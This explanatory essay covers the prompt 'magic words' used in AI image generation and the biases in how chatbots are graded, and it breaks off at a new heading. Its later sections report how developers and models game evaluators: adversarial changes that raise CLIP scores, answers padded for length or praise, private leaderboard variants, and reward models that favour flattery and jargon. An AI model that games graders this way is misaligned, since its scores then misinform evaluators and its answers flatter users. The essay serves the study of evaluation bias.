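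The program could also raise the score through changes that people could not see. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) started with a generated picture of a dog and used gradient steps to increase its match with "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. When they instead increased the average score over randomly altered copies of the picture, the dog soon became a white cat. An invisible change that raises the score of one copy usually fails on the others. Crowson and colleagues had introduced the averaging to steady the program's guidance, but it must also have protected VQGAN+CLIP from some of these changes.

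Dwyer compared a raccoon made by VQGAN+CLIP with raccoons drawn by more than 3,000 human players. The best human drawing had a CLIP similarity of 0.425 with the prompt. The program's picture reached 0.564, higher than any human drawing of any phrase in the game. It also beat every pairing of photograph and caption in a sample of a million from the image site Unsplash. But the program had adjusted its picture to raise its CLIP score, so the score is poor evidence that its raccoon was better. CLIP can still be manipulated in this way. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports raising CLIP scores by 27.3% on average while keeping the images presentable. Converting the altered images to greyscale removed 63.2% of their score, compared with 8.5% for the originals.

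In all these cases the score for a request goes up, but a person sees no corresponding improvement. Adding "unreal engine" has nearly the opposite effect. The picture looks better to a person, but it may match the original request less well, as Dwyer found. The phrase is also much more like an instruction than a trick, because the user gains only the picture and judges it by eye.

Most people who typed "unreal engine" didn't want a video game. They wanted the polish that goes with one, which plain prompts were not giving them. CLIP did have information about quality, though. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (Wang, Chan and Loy, 2022) scored photographs by whether they were closer to "Good photo" or "Bad photo" in a modified version of CLIP. The rank correlations with human ratings were between 0.61 and 0.74 on three collections. Comparing the photographs with a single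 phrase worked poorly, partly because such phrases are ambiguous. "A rich image", for example, could mean an image full of detail or an image about wealth. This ambiguity may be one reason general words of praise were less dependable than the name of a graphics program.

The phrase revealed a gap between CLIP's score and what users wanted. A dull picture of sheep is a correct match for "sheep", but VQGAN+CLIP used the score as if it also measured how much a person would like the result. Liu and Chilton found direct evidence that it doesn't. They saved pictures at every hundredth round up to 1,000 and asked people to choose their favourites. The median choice was round 400, even though VQGAN+CLIP was still optimising the score in later rounds. They suggest that the later pictures may have had exaggerated contrast.

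One reply to Komatsuzaki's post asked whether anyone had used gradient steps to search for the best all-purpose phrase. If such a search had produced a meaningless string of characters, there would be a stronger case that quality phrases exploit something other than their ordinary associations. The users' own phrases consisted of words that people do put beside attractive pictures.

### Oppenlaender's six kinds of modifier

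By the end of 2021 users had so many of these phrases that Oppenlaender set out to classify them. From October to December he made 885 pictures with a VQGAN+CLIP notebook, usually spending about two hours on it each working day. He also followed the community on Twitter, joined its discussions and read its guides. He sorted the prompt additions he found into categories, revising them whenever something didn't fit, and had six categories by the time new prompts stopped requiring more.

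| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject term | Says what to show | "an old car in a meadow" |
| Style modifier | Sets a style, medium or artist | "oil on canvas" |
| Image prompt | Gives a picture as the target | a link to a painting |
| Quality booster | Improves the looks or adds detail | "highly detailed", "#wow" |
| Repeating term | Strengthens a subject or style | "space whale. a whale in space" |
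| Magic term | Adds variety and surprise | "control the soul" |

Oppenlaender's "magic terms" are a narrower group than the magic words discussed so far. For example, someone added "control the soul" to a prompt about an orchestra conductor to make the image more wizard-like, not to improve its quality. In this scheme, "unreal engine" is a quality booster rather than a magic term.

The categories describe what users wanted a phrase to do, which was not always what it did. Oppenlaender acknowledges that styles and quality boosters overlap. "By Greg Rutkowski" names a contemporary fantasy illustrator, so it looks like a style modifier, but people often used it just to get a detailed, attractive picture. This overlap is expected if quality phrases work by association with particular kinds of polished pictures, because they would then add the style of those pictures along with the polish.

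His explanations of why phrases work are less reliable than his classification. He says that "a very very very very beautiful landscape" will probably give a better picture than the same prompt without the repetition, and attributes this to language models getting stuck in loops when they generate text. But CLIP doesn't generate text. It turns the whole prompt into one embedding, so the extra words may simply shift that embedding further towards "beautiful". Oppenlaender warns that some of the community's habits, such as favouring certain seeds, may be folk theories, or beliefs about cause and effect that may not be true.

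People outside the community rarely thought of these phrases. For *Prompting AI Art*, Oppenlaender and two colleagues recruited 125 people online in June 2022 and asked them to write prompts for digital artworks. The participants described their scenes in rich language, but almost none added keywords for style or quality. Fifty of them later saw the pictures their prompts had produced and tried to improve them, without significant success. They had only one round of feedback, whereas the hobbyists of 2021 had been reading one another's prompts for months.

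## Which image keywords worked, and why (2022 to 2024)

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, people carried over the keywords "unreal engine" and "trending on artstation" from VQGAN+CLIP. The keywords worked differently in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP only to encode the prompt and has no evaluator scoring the result. A keyword can work only by steering the generator towards the kind of picture whose training captions contained that word or similar ones.

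The generator starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. At every step it estimates the noise in the current picture $x$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with a blank prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x, \text{blank}) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x, \text{blank})\big]$$

With $s = 1$, the formula gives just the estimate for the prompt. A common setting is $s = 7.5$, which makes the picture follow the prompt, including its keywords, much more closely. Users can also replace the blank prompt with a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, and the formula then pushes the picture away from them.

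### How common the keywords became

For *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) collected 61,467 prompts from Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures. The average prompt was 237 characters long, but only 56 of those described the subject. Most of the rest were modifiers, on average 11 per prompt. "Artstation" appeared 46,357 times, which would put it in about three-quarters of the prompts if none used it twice, and "highly detailed" appeared 26,818 times. People also paid for prompts on the marketplace PromptBase, where the top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 in nine months for roughly $4 each.

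The Lexica figures probably exaggerate how elaborate an ordinary prompt was. Shen and colleagues gathered the 50 closest matches to each of 5,000 prompts, which favours prompts with many near-copies. For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) took 1.8 million different prompts straight from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. The most common lengths were only about 6 to 12 tokens (the words and word fragments the program splits a prompt into). Wang and colleagues also repeat a comparison, made by the programmer Simon Willison and others, of prompt writers to wizards who add spells to a spell book without knowing why they work.

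The most popular keywords changed quickly. In the 2022 prompts that McCormack and colleagues analysed, "trending on artstation" was the fourth most common phrase among Stable Diffusion users and the eighth among Midjourney users. By late 2023 it had dropped out of Midjourney's top ten. McCormack and colleagues say that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed such phrases to produce good pictures and that recent ones don't, but all their 2023 prompts came from Midjourney. The number of Midjourney users in their samples had also grown twentyfold, and the average prompt had become a third shorter, so newcomers who never learned the phrase could explain much of the drop.

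Civitai, where people share offshoots of Stable Diffusion, provides better evidence about that program's users. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) studied the prompts for about six million images posted there between October 2023 and April 2024. "Masterpiece" and "best quality" were the most common terms. "Highly detailed" and "8k" were also in the top 15, but "artstation" was not. "Worst quality" was the third most common term in negative prompts, where people also asked the program to avoid "normal quality". The ranking leaves out Pony Diffusion's score tags, which the researchers removed because the tags don't describe anything.

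De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied the same collection in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* and found that the wording became more uniform over those seven months as users adopted popular tags. About 40% to 50% of submissions exactly repeated an earlier prompt. Repeating a prompt with a new seed produces a new picture but tests no new words, so users tried fewer wordings than the number of prompts suggests.

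Counts like these can't show whether the keywords worked. Shen and colleagues removed the modifiers from a prompt for an ornate treasure chest and got plain chests, using four seeds, but they show only a couple of such examples. Comparing long prompts with short ones doesn't show whether keywords worked either. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.197 between prompt length and people's ratings of the pictures, while *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports about -0.07 between length and a combined quality score for Midjourney pictures. Squaring these correlations shows that length accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ratings and 0.5% of the variation in the Midjourney scores. Even the larger figure may reflect who writes long prompts and what they ask for.

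### Pavlichenko and Ustalov's experiment

In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) ran a test that required far more resources than an ordinary user has. They took the 100 most popular keywords from Stable Diffusion's Discord server and 72 plain descriptions, such as "Interior of an alien spaceship". They used 60 of the descriptions to search for good keywords and kept the other 12 to check the result.

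Stable Diffusion made four pictures for each combination of description and keyword set. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka saw a description without the keywords, along with two groups of four pictures made for it, and chose the more attractive group. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in pictures from DALL-E Mini, a much weaker program, and excluded people who chose them. In all, 12,724 workers compared 597,830 pairs. Pavlichenko and Ustalov then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking of the keyword sets for each description, and averaged each set's ranks across descriptions.

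The researchers couldn't test every set of keywords, since 100 keywords can form more than 100 million billion sets of 15 or fewer. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates from the best ones so far. It represents each set as a row of 100 ones and zeros, one digit per keyword. It began with two sets, one empty and one containing the 15 most popular keywords. In each round it took the two sets with the highest average ranks, swapped a random stretch of digits between them, and gave every digit a 1% chance of flipping, which adds or removes about one keyword per set. The workers then compared the new set's pictures with those from earlier sets. The budget allowed 56 sets, so ranks could range from 1 (worst) to 56 (best).

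| Keyword set | Average rank on the 60 search descriptions | Average rank on the 12 held back |
|---|---|---|
| No keywords | 3.5 | 5.42 |
| 15 most popular | 14.25 | 12.50 |
| Best on the 60 | 43.60 | 38.00 |
| Best on the 12 | 39.32 | 46.00 |

Keywords clearly made the pictures more attractive. Using no keywords ranked near the bottom on both groups of descriptions, and the best set found in the search did far better than the popular keywords. The best set's rank fell from 43.6 to 38 on the 12 new descriptions, but some drop is normal because the top set out of 56 is usually there partly by luck.

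Eight of the 13 keywords in the best set came from the 15 most popular, including "highly detailed", "octane render" and "trending on artstation", so the results don't show that the crowd chose badly. The search added five others, such as "studio lighting" and "hyper realistic", and dropped seven, among them "illustration" and "digital painting". But it started from the popular set and changed only a few keywords at a time, so a useless popular keyword could easily have stayed in.

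To estimate how much each keyword mattered, Pavlichenko and Ustalov trained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict a set's result from its keywords. The most important keyword was "colorful background", which was only 27th in popularity. In this analysis, a keyword is important if it helps predict the result, whether the keyword raises or lowers that result, and they warn that importance does not always mean higher quality. "Colorful background" also appears in the best set, so it probably did help. Still, 56 results are very few for separating the effects of 100 keywords, especially when closely related sets share most of their keywords.

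"Colorful background" is hardly a magic word, since it asks for something visible, and the workers apparently liked what they saw. But it may not have suited every description. One of the 60 descriptions was of a human skull in "deep dark murky water", where a colourful background would be a mistake. Because the workers' task was to choose the more appealing pictures, a keyword could do well in the experiment while making the picture a worse match for the request, as "unreal engine" did with Dwyer's raccoon.

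Average ranks also don't show how large the differences were. The 15 popular keywords had an average rank of 14.25 because most of the other sets beat them, but the margins could have been small or large. Most of those other sets descended from ones that had already done well, so the popular keywords faced unusually strong competition. Pavlichenko and Ustalov acknowledge that their search may have missed much better sets, and they published the pictures and comparisons so that others could continue it from a different starting point.

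### How a useless keyword gains a following

Without thousands of workers, a careful user might compare a keyword ten times, each time making one picture with it and one without, and decide that it works if it wins at least eight. If the keyword does nothing, every comparison is a coin toss, and the chance that it passes is

$$P(\text{at least 8 of 10}) = \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{56}{1024} \approx 5.5\%$$

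There are 45 ways to win exactly eight of ten comparisons, 10 ways to win nine, and 1 way to win all ten. A community that tests 100 useless keywords this way will find about five that seem to work, even if everyone judges the pictures fairly and reports every result.

The test can also miss keywords that help. Suppose 10 keywords out of 100 win 70% of their comparisons on average, while the other 90 have no effect. About four of the useful keywords will pass, along with about five of the useless ones, so more than half of the community's recommended keywords would have no effect. Repeating the test on those nine would usually remove all the useless keywords, but leave only one or two of the useful ones.

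Users had little reason to test a keyword by rerunning the prompt without it. Typing an extra keyword took almost no effort, while removing one might spoil a prompt that worked. A useless keyword in a good prompt also got some of the credit for every good picture the prompt produced.

Some keywords could not have had any effect because Stable Diffusion used only the first 75 tokens of a prompt. Prompt lengths in Wang and colleagues' DiffusionDB spike at exactly 75 tokens, which suggests that many users had gone over the limit. A user who added a keyword past the limit and ran the program with a new seed would still have seen the picture change, but only because of the seed.

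Pavlichenko and Ustalov's list of popular keywords also shows signs of copying. Five names of artists or studios appear exactly 470 times each, and one of them is "frank franzzeta", a misspelling of the fantasy painter Frank Frazetta. Most likely they all come from one long prompt that was submitted hundreds of times. Many people may have copied it, or one person may have kept resubmitting it. Either way, the matching counts are weak evidence that people had discovered five useful keywords.

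Chatbot users have similar beliefs, such as that a model gives better answers if the user promises it a tip or threatens it. A widely shared demonstration showed that GPT-4 wrote more when offered a tip, but longer answers aren't necessarily better. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* that small changes to a prompt, or to how they measured success, could dramatically change the same model's results. Later that year they tested tips and threats on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on the overall score, but changing the prompt could greatly help or hurt performance on individual questions, and it was hard to predict which. Someone who sees a tip improve one answer may therefore wrongly conclude that tips work in general.

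### Score tags in Pony Diffusion

When Stable Diffusion users added "masterpiece" or "highly detailed" to a prompt, the effect depended on which training images happened to have those words in their captions. The developer of Pony Diffusion deliberately added a quality word, "score_9", to the training captions. Oppenlaender would call it a quality booster, and it has no other meaning.

Many of the images already had scores because they came from boorus, community sites where people tag pictures and vote on them. Early versions of Pony Diffusion used these votes, but later versions did not, for reasons the developer explains in an article on Civitai. People vote for what a picture shows as well as how good it is, so explicit images and pictures of favourite characters get higher scores. An image's age also affects its score, and a score of 100 can be in the top 1% on one site but average on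 another.

The developer instead rated about 20,000 images that included sketches, 3D pictures and other styles, since a predictor can misjudge any style missing from its training ratings. The predictor gives each picture a number between 0 and 1, which is converted to one of ten tags from "score_0" to "score_9". In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the developer describes this as a more complicated and opinionated way of asking CLIP what a "masterpiece" is. The tags worked well enough that, according to *Pony Diffusion V6*, users of that version don't need "masterpiece" or "hd".

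In version 5, each caption contained a single score tag, so "score_8" produced pictures from one grade, between 80% and 90% on the scale. To let users ask for anything from 80% up, version 6 had longer labels:

| Image | Label in version 5 | Label in version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best grade | score_9 | score_9 plus five "up" tags, from score_8_up down to score_4_up |
| Next grade | score_8 | score_8 plus four "up" tags, from score_7_up down to score_4_up |

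The generator learned the string of six tags as a unit, rather than what each tag meant, because of how the labels were combined. "Score_9" never appeared without the other five, and "score_8_up" appeared only with "score_9", so nothing in training distinguished those two. The developer compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. "Score_9" alone still has some effect in version 6, but a much weaker one than the full string.

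Some programs, including the developer's own Discord bot, add the tags automatically, so people can rely on them without knowing they exist. Putting "score_4" in the negative prompt is less useful than it looks. The lowest grade in the training captions was 4, because including worse pictures would have made training much more expensive, and the generator can't avoid really bad pictures if it was never trained on them.

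In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, the developer, AstraliteHeart, promised that "score_9" would work by itself in the next version and planned to build the predictor on a larger CLIP model. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* describes the tests that changed the plan for the predictor. After AstraliteHeart gave similar ratings to a few very different pictures with similar poses, vision transformers, another type of image model, ranked any picture with that pose far too highly. Adding ratings to correct such mistakes kept leading to new ones. Newer CLIP models were better at judging aesthetics but less precise, and the old one gave the best results. AstraliteHeart kept it, added 10,000 ratings to cover photorealistic images better, and began collecting choices between pairs of similarly ranked pictures.

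AstraliteHeart could find the preference for poses by comparing different predictors' scores on many pictures, but users of the finished generator can't make that comparison. *Long path to V7 and beyond* also attributes the strange contrast and plastic-looking shading common in early AI images to CLIP, which it says rates pictures differently from people in these cases. If the predictor inherited some of that bias, "score_9" would add it to users' pictures. Users might notice the shading, but they couldn't tell whether it came from CLIP or from the developer's own ratings.

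Version 7 went back to a single score tag, but the tag had much less effect than before. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* calls the scores "no longer very impactful" when the prompt also describes the style in detail. Other words can override them. "Portrait", for example, makes the picture look like a photograph however strongly the user asks for another style.

AstraliteHeart has no definite explanation. One possible cause is the change from CLIP to T5, a language model, for reading the prompt. Version 6 read prompts with the same CLIP model that the predictor used to judge images, which may have made the score tags easier to learn. Chroma, another image generator that doesn't use CLIP to read prompts, has a similar problem. The captions are another possible cause. Each image in version 7 had only one caption, usually a long one with detailed descriptions of lighting, colour and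 medium. A score tag adds little information to a caption that already describes the picture's look so fully, so the generator may learn less from the tag. Both explanations could be true, and AstraliteHeart planned to vary the captions and train for longer in version 7.1.

Version 7 also gives users about 1,800 style tags, each standing for a group of artists with similar styles, so they have other ways to ask for an attractive picture. AstraliteHeart was also working on versions trained directly on human preferences. This training can build a preferred look into the generator, so users get it without typing a tag.

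Other developers still put quality words in captions. For *Asuka-FM* (2026), an anime image generator, the developers sorted 337,000 illustrations into four grades, from "masterpiece" down to "worse score", based on community votes and the number of favourites each received. They kept selected artists' work out of the lower grades to preserve unusual styles, but otherwise relied on the kind of votes that AstraliteHeart had rejected. A user who types "masterpiece" into that model asks for pictures like the ones visitors to an anime site voted for, and those visitors may have voted for a picture just because they liked the character.

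## Length, layout and flattery in the grading of chatbots (2023 to 2025)

People rank chatbots by public vote, as they do anime illustrations. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, opened in April 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported about 30,000 votes in the first month.

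The Arena relies on human voters, not a learned evaluator. But developers can't wait for thousands of votes on every draft of a model, and Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges as a cheaper substitute. A judge read a question and two answers, then picked the better answer or called a tie. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Raw agreement overstates how well a judge matches people, because two raters will often agree by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, is only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

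Zheng and colleagues also tested for a bias towards long answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical. Hardly any reader wants the same list twice, so preferring the padded answer was an error rather than a matter of taste.

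### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford, used an LLM judge to rank chatbots on a public leaderboard. A chatbot answers 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote earlier, and the chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The benchmark's developers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length bias, because human raters had shown similar biases in the data the developers analysed. That was reasonable for a research tool but worked less well for a leaderboard, where a chatbot's developer could make its answers much longer than human raters would have tolerated.

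Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a developer could raise a model's score by changing one line of the prompt. They asked several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when wordy. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, scored 24.4% when wordy, outranking the concise GPT-4 Turbo.

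To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's choices. It predicts the chance that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in quality between the models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the difference in length, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last part accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. Dubois and colleagues fit the equation, then set the length part to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates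 how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the wordy Claude 2.1 fell well behind it, at 30.3%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won. They may have left out something useful, or the correction may not remove all of the bias.

The corrected leaderboard also matched Chatbot Arena's ranking more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. The improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Human voters like long answers too, so the improvement, if real, suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than they did.

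Commercial models generally rose in the corrected ranking, and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 gained 20 places. The biggest falls were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. Those models could also have become wordy because their reward models scored long answers higher, without anyone optimising for AlpacaEval.

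A developer could exploit the correction by shortening answers wherever the model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and cancel them. Dubois and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute a loss to the model's quality first and to length only afterwards.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena had their own doubts about its ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, opens by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. Part of the answer was style. The Arena was already using the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores, and LMSYS added terms for four features, namely length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases:

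$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then puts all four features on a common scale, on which length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

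Suppose a wordy model wins 55% of its battles against a terse one. Without style control, its lead in strength is the logarithm of its odds of winning, ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201, so it ranks higher. Now suppose its answers are always one unit longer on the common scale but otherwise laid out the same way. The extra length adds 0.249 to the log-odds, so the difference in strength is 0.201 − 0.249 = −0.048. At equal length the wordy model would win only 48.8% of the time, so it now ranks below the terse one. The real regression estimates all the strengths and weights together, from battles in which the difference in length varies.

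Some actual changes were much larger:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for layout alone moved Grok-2-mini as far as controlling for length alone, although length had by far the larger weight. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so when the regression omits length, the layout weights include some of its effect, and the weight for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

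The same overlap affects anything else that correlates with length. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so style control may remove some credit for real quality. It said it hoped to use randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues on the site's staff applied the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to label each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After they controlled for length and layout, tone had a much smaller weight than length, and the number of emojis had almost none. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Tuning a chatbot to win these votes could make it sound more pleased with its user,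 though a cheerful tone isn't the same as flattery.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which Simon Willison reproduces, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, which put it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed that the downloadable version was the same, but quickly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the site.

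LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the questions, answers and votes. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals'. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The public version of Maverick later entered the ranking in 32nd place. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions and blamed the uneven quality people saw on early problems in setting up the models.

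Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and layout account for little of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the experimental Maverick was among the models that lost places when Chen and colleagues also controlled for tone and emojis. It may also have been better in ways unrelated to style. The gap is probably smaller than the ranks suggest, because many models had nearly the same score, according to The Decoder.

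People, not a learned evaluator, had read Meta's answers and voted for them. But when other people read the published battles, some were appalled. The newsletter thezvi includes a comment calling the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad", as well as a recipe for winning on LMArena that starts with praising the user. A voter may find one enthusiastic answer charming but notice the formula after reading dozens in a row, and a ranking based on single encounters would not reflect that change of mind.

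The experimental Maverick was one of many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data on two million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could try several versions and publish only the one it liked best. The highest of several scores is usually partly luck, as with Pavlichenko and Ustalov's best keyword set.

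Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, which also competes on the site, tested this with Cohere's own models. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the time.

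LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, so the site had not shown them to be different. LMArena calculates that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also says that any developer may test private versions if the site has capacity. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

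New votes remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of voters' taste. If the 27 variants differed in how long, cheerful or heavily formatted their answers were, the winner would be the one whose style voters liked best, and the next 2,000 voters would probably like it too. LMArena counts this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Willison was most interested in how private testing encourages companies to game the ranking, and he complained that the site's first response, on Twitter, skipped over this.

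Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data improved a model's results on a related benchmark, ArenaHard. Raising the Arena's share of the training data from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little gain on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the Arena itself, but still good evidence that a model can learn from such data how to score well with an LLM judge.

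### Which tastes come from people

A reward model that favours lists may have learned a preference that people have, or it may have given the lists in its training data more weight than people did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by giving people and models the same counterfactual pairs. They tested five features with 100 questions each. Most of the questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, which call for specific answers.

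GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that both versions would contain the small wording changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions needed expertise.

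They then tested four reward models, all trained on the same open collection of preference data, called Skywork, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average results for the reward models were:

| Feature | What the exaggerated version does | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Turns the answer into a list | 89.5% | About as often |
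| Vagueness | Mentions many points without detail | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | Uses more words for the same content | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | Replaces plain words with technical ones | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user and echoes their views | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

By this measure, the bias toward lists comes from people, while the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness come largely from the models themselves. Reward models did not favor jargon overall, but they chose it more than twice as often as people did.

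Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice in a particular pair differed from the human majority's. Across all five features, they differed 39.4% of the time. They differed in more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists. The low figure for lists is weak evidence that models and people judge individual pairs alike, because they would disagree in only 19% of pairs even if each picked the list 89.5% of the time without regard to the question.

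Reward models chose the flattering version of an answer about as often as people did, but were not much better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people preferred it. They disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing when people choose the flattering version half the time.

Part of the trouble is that the human judges often disagreed. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges made the same choice in only about 22% of the flattery pairs and 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. If the judges had chosen at random, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. The majority vote is therefore an unreliable standard for flattery and length. It is a much better one for vagueness, although the judges of those pairs were also the people running the study.

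LLM judges chose the flattering version between 75% and 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The other large differences between their choices and people's involved length and vagueness. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge to save money, expecting the same preferences, may therefore get a more flattering chatbot.

To find the source of the reward models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The slight preference for jargon may have come from questions where technical terms belonged, but the reward models apparently learned to favor jargon in general. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with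 a reward model's choices on the test pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who build on work on sycophancy by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, suggest that models may learn flattery in the same way, from data in which people chose agreeable answers more often. Their results give this explanation only modest support. It could explain why the reward models favored flattery about as much as people did, but not why the LLM judges favored it far more. Developers don't publish the preference data used to train those judges.

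The researchers then tried to train the biases out of the reward models. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer, and kept that answer labelled as the loser. After training on such pairs, the reward models' choices differed from people's 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement over length barely changed. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, but chance could explain those increases. A small rise would be expected for these two features because the reward models had favoured them no more than people did, and the new training pushed that preference below the human level.

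### Newer judges and today's rankings

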